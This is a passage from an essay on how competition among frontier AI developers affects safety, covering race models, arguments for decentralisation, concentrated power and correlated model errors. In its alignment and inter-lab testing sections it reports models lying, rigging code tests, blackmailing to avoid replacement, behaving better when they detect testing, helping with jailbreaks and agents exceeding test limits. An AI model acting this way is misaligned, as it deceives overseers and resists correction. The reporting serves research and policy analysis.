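Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes the opposite, that each developer, or lab, has its own computing power and a new lab doesn't reduce what the others have. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

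Labs share a hazard, which is the monthly chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Part of it comes from using a capable model and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Hazards add up over time, so 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or an 11% chance of catastrophe.

Safety research reduces the hazard at every later stage. With Gan's numbers, an extra year of it cuts later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. Slower development gives safety research more time to build up, but it also adds months of exposure to dangerous models. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay "the value of a month".

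A lab has two reasons not to wait. Each month of delay reduces the value of money by *r* = 0.25%. Waiting also lowers the lab's chance of winning Π, the prize for commercial leadership, which is added to the value *B* that each lab has if there is no catastrophe. The importance of a head start depends on κ, here 7.5% a month. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Against two otherwise equal rivals, its chance of winning would rise from 33% to 55%.

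Each of *N* labs counts only its own share of the hazard it creates, or 1/*N* of the value of a month. A month's delay costs it *r*, plus κ(*N* − 1)/*N* × Π/(Π + *NB*) for the lower chance of winning. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hazard reduction that a lab demands before it accepts the delay:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*)

With three labs and a prize of 3*B*, Π/(Π + *NB*) is 3/6, or one half. The demand is then 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × ½, or about 8.3% a month, which means one more month must reduce the cumulative hazard by about 0.083.

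Gan compares this with a research limit that binds every lab and is set at the level best for the labs jointly. No lab loses ground to a rival when all slow down together, and jointly the labs take the whole hazard into account. They would therefore accept a month's delay if it reduced the hazard by just 0.25%.

| | Reduction demanded for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
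|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth lab makes no further difference to the speed, because four labs already spend everything on research except the 5% for safety.

The 75% in this table is an assumption, and Gan does not present it as an estimate. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as do the 18 months and the three companies. Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research, and picked the value of κ that makes three labs do so. The row for three labs therefore restates Gan's assumptions. The other rows are results of the model, but they would change if those assumptions changed.

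The common rule also looks better than any rule likely to be adopted. To reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%, it requires labs to stop nearly all capability research and take almost six years over the takeoff. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the chance would be 47%, which is still well below 75% but a much smaller improvement.

Gan separates the effect of the prize from that of the externality, the hazard each lab imposes on the others. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which closes about 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab instead counted all the hazard from its own research while the prize still rewarded speed, the chance would fall only to 33%. Removing the prize's effect after that would close the remaining 39% of the gap. The average for the prize over the two orders is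 about 65%. (If all labs published their findings immediately, both problems would disappear in the model, since nobody could get ahead.)

Gan repeats this calculation for a lower-risk case, in which development at full speed has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. In this case, removing the prize's effect first closes 69% of the gap, and removing it closes 44% on average over the two orders. The contest for leadership is still important, but no longer clearly the main problem. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs use half of their compute for research. The prize would still reward speed, but it could not explain a race as fast as the one Gan assumes.

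The most important assumption is that waiting makes AI safer. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, a month's delay would only add a month of danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. People who think safety researchers must study the most advanced models to learn much have a reason to doubt the whole calculation, since a slower race would also delay the researchers' access to those models.

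### How much risk an extra developer adds

In Gan's main calculation, the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. A new lab reduces each existing lab's share of the responsibility for that hazard, which makes them all less careful. It might be more realistic to assume that each lab adds its own hazard, since an additional lab is one more place where something can go wrong.

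Gan also considers that case, holding each lab's hazard at its three-lab level. With the same values of *r*, κ and Π, the revised formula gives demands of about 7.5%, 8.3%, 8.0% and 7.5% a month for two, three, four and five labs. Above three, each lab becomes a little more willing to wait, because the prize is a smaller part of what the labs together stand to lose. But the total danger still rises with each added lab up to five, the most Gan considers, because the extra caution is too small to offset the additional sources of hazard.

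In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes each of them more careful. But in a paper co-written a year later, Polborn found that splitting a fixed pool among more firms increases the danger.

In Polborn's model, each firm decides how tightly to restrict its technology, such as how much an AI may do without permission. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but at some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The firm with the loosest restrictions determines whether that happens. If all firms are equally careful and one relaxes its restrictions, the danger rises as much as if they all had. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a team can expect its carelessness to matter only one time in five.

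The gain from relaxing safety also shrinks as rivals are added, because a slightly more powerful product is less likely to change the winner when there are many strong competitors. This gain is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 with two firms, 0.22 with three, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. But each firm's expected share of the prize shrinks too, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe. Two firms can be worse than three only if winning is worth less to a firm than avoiding a catastrophe.

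A single reckless newcomer could undo the benefit of larger numbers, because the firm that values winning most determines how careful all the others can be. There is also always an equilibrium in which every firm drops all restrictions, since no firm can make the world safer by being careful alone. If a small advantage nearly decides the contest, this is the only equilibrium, even when the prize is tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

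Which model fits AI better depends on the danger. If all advanced models become uncontrollable at about the same level of freedom, then whether a catastrophe happens depends on the developer that gives its models the most freedom, as Polborn assumes. Accidents and thefts depend on each developer's own precautions, and ten developers have more chances to fail than three. The incidents so far look more like accidents at particular companies, so Gan's version with a fixed hazard per lab, in which more labs mean more risk, seems to fit them better.

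Gan and Polborn agree that a single developer would be more careful than two rivals, but they disagree about the effect of adding more rivals. That disagreement matters more in practice now that at least two companies are at the frontier. Theory supports the claim that rivalry is dangerous much more strongly than the claim that ten rivals are more dangerous than three.

### Releasing too early or too late

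In every model so far, competition does harm only by making developers hurry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that it can also make them wait too long. In their model, two firms each have a finished AI system that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or later. An early release reveals whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the firm can withdraw it, but only after it has done some harm, and the firm pays for part of that harm. A firm that waits can test its system privately, though the tests may be wrong. The firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market.

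Even a firm with no competitors may choose badly. Its interests match the public's only if the ratio of public harm to the damages it pays equals the ratio of customer benefit to its profit. If customers gain $2 for each $1 of profit, the interests match when the public suffers $2 of harm for each $1 the firm pays in damages. If the public would suffer $20 instead, the firm will be too willing to release early. Careful liability rules could correct this for a single firm, but competition adds a separate problem.

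That problem is clearest when private tests are perfect. Nobody then learns anything from an early release, and Choi and colleagues assume that it loses money at first, so the two firms would do best together if both waited. Each may still release early to get ahead of the other.

The temptation to release early is greater when the two systems are similar. Developers who build models in the same way, which Choi and colleagues call homogenization, tend to have the same flaws. An invented example shows why shared flaws increase the temptation. Each system is safe with probability 80%, and releasing early loses a developer 2 on average. The later market is worth 10. If both systems are safe, the developers get 5 each when they release together, but when one releases first, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If only one system is safe, its developer takes the whole market regardless of timing. Releasing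 early therefore gains a developer 3 in the later market, whether or not its rival also releases early, but only if both systems are safe.

If the systems are unrelated, both are safe 64% of the time. A firm that releases early then gains 1.92 on average and loses 2, so both firms wait. If the systems are identical, both are safe 80% of the time and the average gain is 2.4, so both firms release early, and each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4. A firm has more reason to hurry when its rival's product is likely to work whenever its own does.

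Similarity has the opposite effect when private tests are poor. If one firm releases a system, its rival learns whether its own system is safe without taking any risk, so each may wait for the other. For example, if the tests reveal nothing, the first firm's share is only 6 out of 10 and it loses 5 by releasing early, then it gains 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 later, slightly less than it loses. Its rival would gain 3.2 and lose nothing. Neither firm releases, so neither finds out whether the technology is safe, though an early release by one of them would have left the pair 3 better off.

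Whether competition leads to too many or too few early releases depends partly on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, firms release too early when this probability is low and release early too rarely when it is higher. They also find that when it is very high, neither firm releases early, which is what the two would have agreed to anyway. Competition therefore does most to cause premature releases when developers think their systems are probably safe, as they do for most AI models released today.

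Better testing does not reliably stop two firms from rushing to release. It makes waiting more useful to them jointly, but it also reduces how much each firm can learn from its rival's release beyond what its own tests show. Once the rival has released, a firm that waits mostly just loses customers. When tests are more informative than a rival's release, each firm is therefore more eager to release early if it expects the other to do so. Both may then rush for fear of missing out, even though both would have waited if each had trusted the other to wait.

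Choi and colleagues conclude that better liability rules may not be enough, and that governments may have to restrict early releases directly. Their model has only two firms, so it can't show whether a third would make either mistake more common. They also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm. This is reasonable for an AI model that runs on the developer's own servers, if the harm is limited and somebody notices it in time. But nobody can withdraw an AI model with open weights, so releasing one early is more harmful than their theory assumes.

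## The case that many developers are safer than one

Supporters of decentralized development argue that competition may make AI safer because customers, staff and regulators can reward careful developers. In the race models, by contrast, safety work only slows a developer down. Supporters also argue that a single developer would create dangers of its own, even if it had no reason to hurry.

### Alignment improved while developers competed

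An AI model is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend, without deceiving them or pursuing other aims. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition between developers has made models better aligned. He says the pressure to release new models gave developers a strong reason to build tools that find and correct bad behaviour. This is plausible, since a model that lies about its work is both more dangerous and less useful to customers.

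Rinehart's main evidence comes from automated audits. One AI model, the auditor, receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on a criminal market. The auditor holds a long conversation with the model under test and tries to draw it into deception, sabotage or helping a criminal. Another model then scores the conversation. Rinehart reports that scores from Petri, an auditing tool made by Anthropic, improved a great deal during 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

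Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gives more detail in his January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*. The worry in early 2025 was that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, was teaching models to cheat. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 often rigged the tests meant to check its code. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in the audits than the models Anthropic had released in May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with it. Leike found that simple remedies worked well. In one set of tests, earlier models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Anthropic added some training material aimed at this kind of behaviour, and the blackmail almost disappeared.

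This is good evidence that rival developers improved at the same time, but much weaker evidence that rivalry was the reason. Nobody knows how a single developer would have done over the same months. Rinehart also mentions that xAI (now SpaceXAI) did not improve. It faced the same competition as the others, so poor alignment cannot have hurt a developer very badly in the market.

The audits may also miss a lot, because models sometimes notice that they are being tested and then behave better. Anthropic thinks this accounts for little of the improvement in its own models, but Leike could not say the same of other developers' models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is more pessimistic, arguing that current models try to look successful at a task whether or not they have succeeded. It does not consider this deliberate sabotage, but expects catastrophe if developers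 never fix it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but argues that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

Rinehart himself says the trend may not last. He relies on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's idea that society has to search for safety because people often learn which precautions work only afterwards. Each correction makes the next one easier, so stopping the search also has a drawback. The idea works best for failures that people can survive and learn from. It also requires people to recognise failures, which Leike warns they may be unable to do once models do work that nobody understands.

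### A race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that one company can pull others towards better practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

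Publishing safety methods also helps, because rivals can adopt them. A developer loses less by sharing a safety method than by sharing a method for making models more capable, and it is safer itself when its rivals' models are safer.

Recruits and customers can only put pressure on a developer if they have somewhere else to go. A researcher who disliked the practices of the world's only frontier developer would have to leave the field, or at least stop working on the best models. Amodei's argument is therefore a reason to want at least two or three frontier developers, though it does not show that ten would be better.

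Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. A company has more influence when it leads, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic could therefore raise its rivals' standards and still leave everyone less time to make AI safe. He believes the company's record supports the strategy, but he is not a neutral judge, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and now wants laws that would slow development, which suggests he does not expect the race to the top to be enough.

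### Faults that customers can and cannot see

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the economics of product safety to AI. Markets reward safety only when buyers and sellers can both tell how safe a product is, and when harm also hurts the seller through lost customers, a damaged reputation, lawsuits or fines. Drug companies gain a lot from being first, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the market together make failures expensive. AI developers have the same incentives in a weaker form. A developer that could keep every competitor out would probably have even weaker market incentives, though it would still have some.

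An unreliable product meets these conditions well. Suppose a coding agent destroys some of a customer's files once in every 1,000 tasks. A business that gives it 200 tasks a day will lose files about six times a month. With a rival's agent that does this a tenth as often, the business would lose files about once every seven weeks. The business can notice the difference within a month or two and switch, which costs the careless developer money and gives it a good reason to fix the fault. If that developer had no rivals, the customer could only complain or stop using AI.

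Suppose the danger is a catastrophe that would cost society $1 trillion. A careful developer's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it each year, and a careless developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance. After ten years, the careless developer still has a 99% chance of a clean record, so customers have almost no way to tell the two apart.

Liability does not solve this problem either, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If the careless developer is worth $200 billion and halves its risk, society saves $500 million a year in expected harm, but the developer's expected loss falls by at most $100 million. A testing programme that achieved this for $200 million a year would be worth its cost to the public but not to the developer. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that companies may give too little weight to the worst failures if their liability stops at what they can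 pay.

Other faults are visible to the buyer but harm somebody else. Faulty car brakes endanger the driver, but also pedestrians, who did not choose the car. With AI, the buyer may even want the fault. If one model won't write scam messages, a fraudster will look for one that will, and competition then rewards the less careful developer.

Buyers can also reward a fault without knowing it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. In the sales version, a model wrote two pitches for a real product, and 20 customers simulated by another AI model chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. They did the same with election messages and social media posts, and used a separate model to check for harmful content before and after training.

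With one training method, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's about 56% of the time, and the share that misdescribed the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Real people preferred the new pitches by a similar margin. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. Harmful behaviour increased in nine cases out of ten, even though the instructions told the models to be truthful.

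Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The simulated customers also chose only once and never found out whether the pitch was true, so dishonesty could not damage the seller's reputation. The experiment is therefore a warning about faults that buyers cannot see. It is weak evidence about products customers use every day, where competition has the best chance of improving safety.

### Rivals with different biases

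Competition might also protect users even if no developer is trustworthy. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults medical AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company sponsors a model, these biases cancel out.

Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and each company values good treatment plus a bonus of 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug. The average of the two companies' aims then contains a bonus of 0.1 whichever drug the doctor picks, so it ranks the treatments exactly as the doctor would. Collina and colleagues require only that some weighted combination of the developers' aims comes close to the user's:

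*u* ≈ *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c*

Here *u* is the value of an outcome to the user, each *U* is its value to one of the *k* developers, the weights *w* are zero or more, and *c* is a constant.

In one version of their model, the user tries every AI model and picks the most useful. Suppose a patient would do 0.1 better on drug B, but the doctor is using company A's model, which recommends drug A. Company B can offer a completely honest model, which the doctor will prefer after trying both. Company B then gains 0.1 from the better treatment and 0.2 from the sale, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. In general, if the user could do noticeably better, at least one developer would gain by offering a more honest model. Competition therefore improves the user's position until it is about as good as with a perfectly aligned model.

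Collina and colleagues also tested whether such combinations exist. They used a language model with a handwritten prompt to simulate a person judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, and up to 100 reworded versions of the prompt to simulate imperfectly aligned models. The best weighted combination of the versions matched the simulated person much better than any single version did. They found the same with film ratings and with real people's answers to opinion polls. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users who want different things, provided that developers can adapt their models to each user.

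The result fails if the developers all have the same bias. If both medical models flattered the doctor, no weighted average would remove the flattery. Users must also be able to find out how a model behaves before they rely on it, so the result doesn't cover rare catastrophic failures. Nor does it cover harm to the public, since a fraudster with many AI models to choose from would also get good help.

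### Power in one developer's hands

A single developer might take every precaution and still be dangerous because of the power it held. The most detailed comparison of one developer with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 Forethought research note in which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would change if the West merged all its AGI work into one project.

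A merged project would have more resources than any of the separate ones, and no Western rival with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. Today, a developer that kept its best model to itself would lose customers to a competitor that released its own. A single project could keep its most capable systems for its own use and leave everyone else with weaker ones. It would probably also work more closely with the US government, so developers and the government, which now check each other's power, might become a single centre of power.

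Hadshar and Davidson think that having a single AGI project would make it easier for a small group to seize power. For example, insiders might train the project's models to be secretly loyal to them, and fewer outside experts would be able to discover it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the more extreme possibility that if AI begins to improve itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice.

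Hadshar and Davidson doubt that safeguards written into a single project's founding rules would hold, such as legal requirements to sell access to its models, publish its risk assessments and stay out of politics. A company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, but a single project would do so only while somebody could still enforce the rules against it. A project run jointly by several governments would at least divide control among them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for such a project.

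There are also serious arguments for a single project. It would end most of the racing between Western developers. It would also have fewer systems to protect from thieves, and the government would probably help protect them. But it would be a more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it might have as many staff and buildings to protect as the separate companies combined.

A merged project might also gain a large lead over China by pooling the West's chips, and a developer with a secure lead has time to wait. Askell and colleagues note that in a continuing technology race, the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, a leader with a bigger lead can be safer and still win. With a year's lead, a project could spend several months on testing at the most dangerous stage and still finish first.

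That argument assumes that the project has a real lead, and that its managers know about it and choose to use it for safety. Hadshar and Davidson point out that China might respond by merging its own developers or trying harder to steal the West's models. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause. The two leading American companies are nearly level now, so neither has a secure lead to use for safety.

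They tentatively conclude that centralization would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They stress their uncertainty and list ways they could be wrong. They think governments could regulate several developers well enough to limit racing, but a reader who doubts this has more reason to want one project. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thought it was 50% might accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange for even a modest reduction in that risk.

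Hadshar and Davidson also believe that the number of projects matters less than how well people design and govern them. One of their suggestions is a central project that trains and tests the most capable models, then shares slightly less capable ones with private companies to adapt and sell. Another is to keep several developers but require each to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. Both designs are meant to limit racing without giving one organisation full control.

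### Who can check a developer's claims

One developer would be easier to inspect than a dozen. Inspectors could work permanently at its offices and data centres, and no rival in another country could gain by escaping inspection. But inspectors also need expertise, and most of the experts work for the developers.

*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a 2026 essay by Asawa and Gonzalez, argues that governments already depend for advice on the companies they are trying to regulate, because few people outside the leading companies know how the most capable models are made or what they can do. The companies also decide which outside evaluators get access, what they may examine and how much they may publish. With several developers, a regulator who doubts one company's claims can at least ask the experts at another. The risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry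 it oversees, is one that Vipra and Korinek warn about, and it is greatest when there is only one company to listen to. Asawa and Gonzalez propose permanent public-interest institutions that would do their own research at the frontier. These institutions could also help check a single developer, if it gave them access.

Rival developers can test the safety of each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their released models in the summer of 2025. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards around its own models for the tests. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in tests of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. In tests of factual accuracy,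 the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.

According to VentureBeat, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were willing to help simulated criminals in Anthropic's tests, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic also found that o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, and a company would be unlikely to invent a result that favours a competitor. Models from both companies sometimes flattered users and approved of their harmful decisions.

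The comparison was useful because a 70% refusal rate is hard to judge without seeing how another developer's model handles the same questions. Anthropic said that no single team could think of every useful test, and OpenAI valued tests in areas it had explored less, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing.

But OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found in the exercise mostly matched problems it was already working on. Both companies tested models that the public was already using, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release them. Either competitor could also have refused to take part.

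Governments can do this kind of testing without help from a rival. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had found 19 events in which AI agents went beyond the agreed limits of a cybersecurity test. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another developer's. The institute could have tested a monopolist's models in the same way, but it would have had no other developer's models to compare them with. Here, the comparison showed that more than one company's models had the problem.

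### One flaw in every model

If everyone depended on one developer, the whole economy would be exposed to its faults and to any decision about who may use its models. Asawa and Gonzalez cite a 2026 US government directive to suspend access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers could turn to other developers' models, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had been the only supplier.

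Having several developers gives more protection when their models don't have the same flaws. In the invented example below, each model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and the developers have equal numbers of users. In the last column, half of each model's risk comes from a flaw that all five would share.

| | One developer | Five developers, unrelated flaws | Five developers, half the risk shared |
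|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model has the flaw | 10% | 41% | 28% |
| Every model has the flaw | 10% | 0.001% | 5% |
| Average share of users affected | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With five unrelated models, it is much more likely that some users will have trouble, but there is almost always a working alternative. That is a good tradeoff if the worst outcome is losing every model at once, as it might be for hospitals or banks, but a bad one if a single flawed model is enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone release a dangerous virus. In that case, five developers are about four times as dangerous as one, and making their models more alike would lower the risk. Anyone making an argument about shared flaws therefore needs to specify which kind of failure they mean.

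Language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of such cases, though neither company had announced any connection.

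Two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different developers. Accuracy had a larger effect. Agreement on wrong answers rose by about 5 points when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount by which the models differed. This weakens the case for decentralization because it suggests that models from different frontier developers may become more alike as they improve.

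Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which employers use AI models to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. If all 20 used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. When employers used a variety of real models, about 20% got none, even though the models shared many errors, and some of those applicants may have been poor candidates. When employers chose only from each company's latest model, slightly more applicants got no interviews than when employers chose models at random, but still far fewer than when all employers used the same one.

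*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found strong similarity in forecasting as well. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. Averaging three unbiased, equally accurate forecasts reduces the mean squared error by two-thirds if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only about 15% if the correlation is 0.78.

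Some of this similarity, however, does not come from shared flaws. If three good forecasters each gave a 70% chance to something that then didn't happen, all three would have the same error. Likewise, a question with one very tempting wrong answer will lead people who have never met to make the same mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of how alike models are can change drastically with the baseline for independence and with the models and questions included. The 33% in the study by Kim and colleagues is a low baseline, so comparing it with 60% probably exaggerates how much of the agreement comes from building models in similar ways.

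Shared errors also weaken the argument that rivals can check one another. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others' answers and found that the graders overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. Automated safety audits, which use one model to judge another, could fail in the same way. A new developer whose models resemble everyone else's would add another source of accidents without adding much of a check. A developer that used different data and training methods would be more useful, even if its models were somewhat less accurate.

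## Where advances in AI have come from

If independent developers try different things, the history of AI should include advances that one organisation missed or neglected and another took up. Four advances that strongly shaped today's language models are the transformer, large-scale pretraining, reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, and the efficiency methods that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024.

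| Advance | First appeared | Early use by a rival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 | 12 months |
| Pretrained transformer | OpenAI, June 2018 | Google's BERT, October 2018 | 4 months |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek's preview model, November 2024 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek's compressed attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |

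### The transformer

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. In September 2014, the university researchers Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added "attention" to a translation model, which let it give more weight to the source words most relevant to the next word of the translation.

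In June 2017, eight researchers, nearly all at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. Their design, the transformer, dropped the running summary that earlier designs kept and relied on attention. Chips could then process all the words of a training text at once, which made much larger training runs practical. The original experiments were cheap, and the larger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips.

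OpenAI used the transformer for its first GPT model in 2018 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but it did not open a general chatbot to the public until March 2023. The replacement effect may be part of the reason, since a chatbot could draw people away from the search pages where Google sells advertising. Google also worried that false answers would damage its reputation.

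Google had the staff, the chips and the invention, so it could plausibly have done all of this alone, though it would probably have taken longer to release a chatbot to the public.

### Large-scale pretraining

The idea of training a model on ordinary text before teaching it a particular task is older than GPT. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google tried it with recurrent networks in 2015, and the small teaching organisation fast.ai and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI published successful versions in early 2018. That June, OpenAI combined this pretraining with the transformer. It then kept enlarging the model, from 117 million parameters in 2018 to 1.5 billion in 2019 and 175 billion in GPT-3, described in May 2020.

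In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as its size, data and compute grow. The formulas wrongly implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In March 2022, DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute because it was trained on more than four times as much text.

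This is probably the best example of a rival improving on an advance. OpenAI committed to scale earlier than Google did, and then DeepMind found the error in OpenAI's recipe. DeepMind had followed much the same recipe when it built Gopher, so it was also correcting itself. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 and, as Vipra and Korinek recount, kept it separate from its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, until 2023. One company can evidently maintain two research groups that think differently, at least for a while.

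### Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

In January 2022, Google researchers reported that large models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. Two months later, researchers at Stanford and Google trained a model on its own written solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. OpenAI took this much further with o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, which it trained through reinforcement learning to work on a problem at length before replying. OpenAI did not publish the training method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

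DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, and on 20 January 2025 it published the weights of the finished model, R1, with a paper explaining the method. During training, the model attempts each mathematics or programming problem several times, and a program checks the answers. Training makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer that scored above the average for that problem. In one experiment, DeepSeek applied this method directly to a pretrained model, with no human-written solutions, and the model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Moonshot published a similar method on the same day as R1.

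OpenAI had already developed the method and trained a strong model with it, so it did not need a rival for either step. DeepSeek explained the method publicly, which let everyone else build on it. Moonshot reached a similar result at about the same time, which suggests that several developers were close to it and that removing any one of them would have delayed it by months at most.

Rivalry creates more organisations that could use a discovery, but it also gives the discoverer a reason to hide it, which is a problem for the case for competition. Rivals could not have improved the transformer so quickly if Google had not published it in full. By March 2023, however, OpenAI was citing "the competitive landscape" among its reasons for not disclosing even the size of GPT-4.

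### DeepSeek's efficiency methods

DeepSeek's methods also improved on earlier ideas. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each word, so it needs less computation than other models of its size. Academic researchers proposed the idea in 1991, and Google applied it to large language models in January 2017. In January 2024, DeepSeek published a version with many small sub-networks, plus some that the model always uses. In May, it added a way to compress the data that a transformer stores about earlier text while generating more, which reduced the memory needed for that data by 93% compared with DeepSeek's previous model.

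DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, combined these methods. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each word or part of a word. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, and noted that this excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used a very similar design.

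American export controls limited which chips DeepSeek could buy, so it had an unusually strong reason to use computing power efficiently. This supports the idea that separate organisations, because they face different constraints, differ more than teams within one company do. But it is hard to know how much DeepSeek added, because OpenAI and Google do not publish most of their efficiency methods and may have found some of the same ones earlier.

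Google contributed important early work to all four advances, which counts against the view that many frontier developers were necessary. This resembles Bell Labs, where a rich company made discoveries and others did more with them. University researchers also developed attention and the original mixture of experts, on far smaller budgets than a frontier developer's.

### How much of the progress depends on scale

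In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied where improvements in pretraining methods came from. They started from an earlier estimate that better methods produced a gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, meaning that the same performance took 1/22,000 as much compute.

The researchers first removed improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change from an LSTM to a transformer, suggested a total factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9 because the individual gains overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements not tested in these experiments still left the total under 100.

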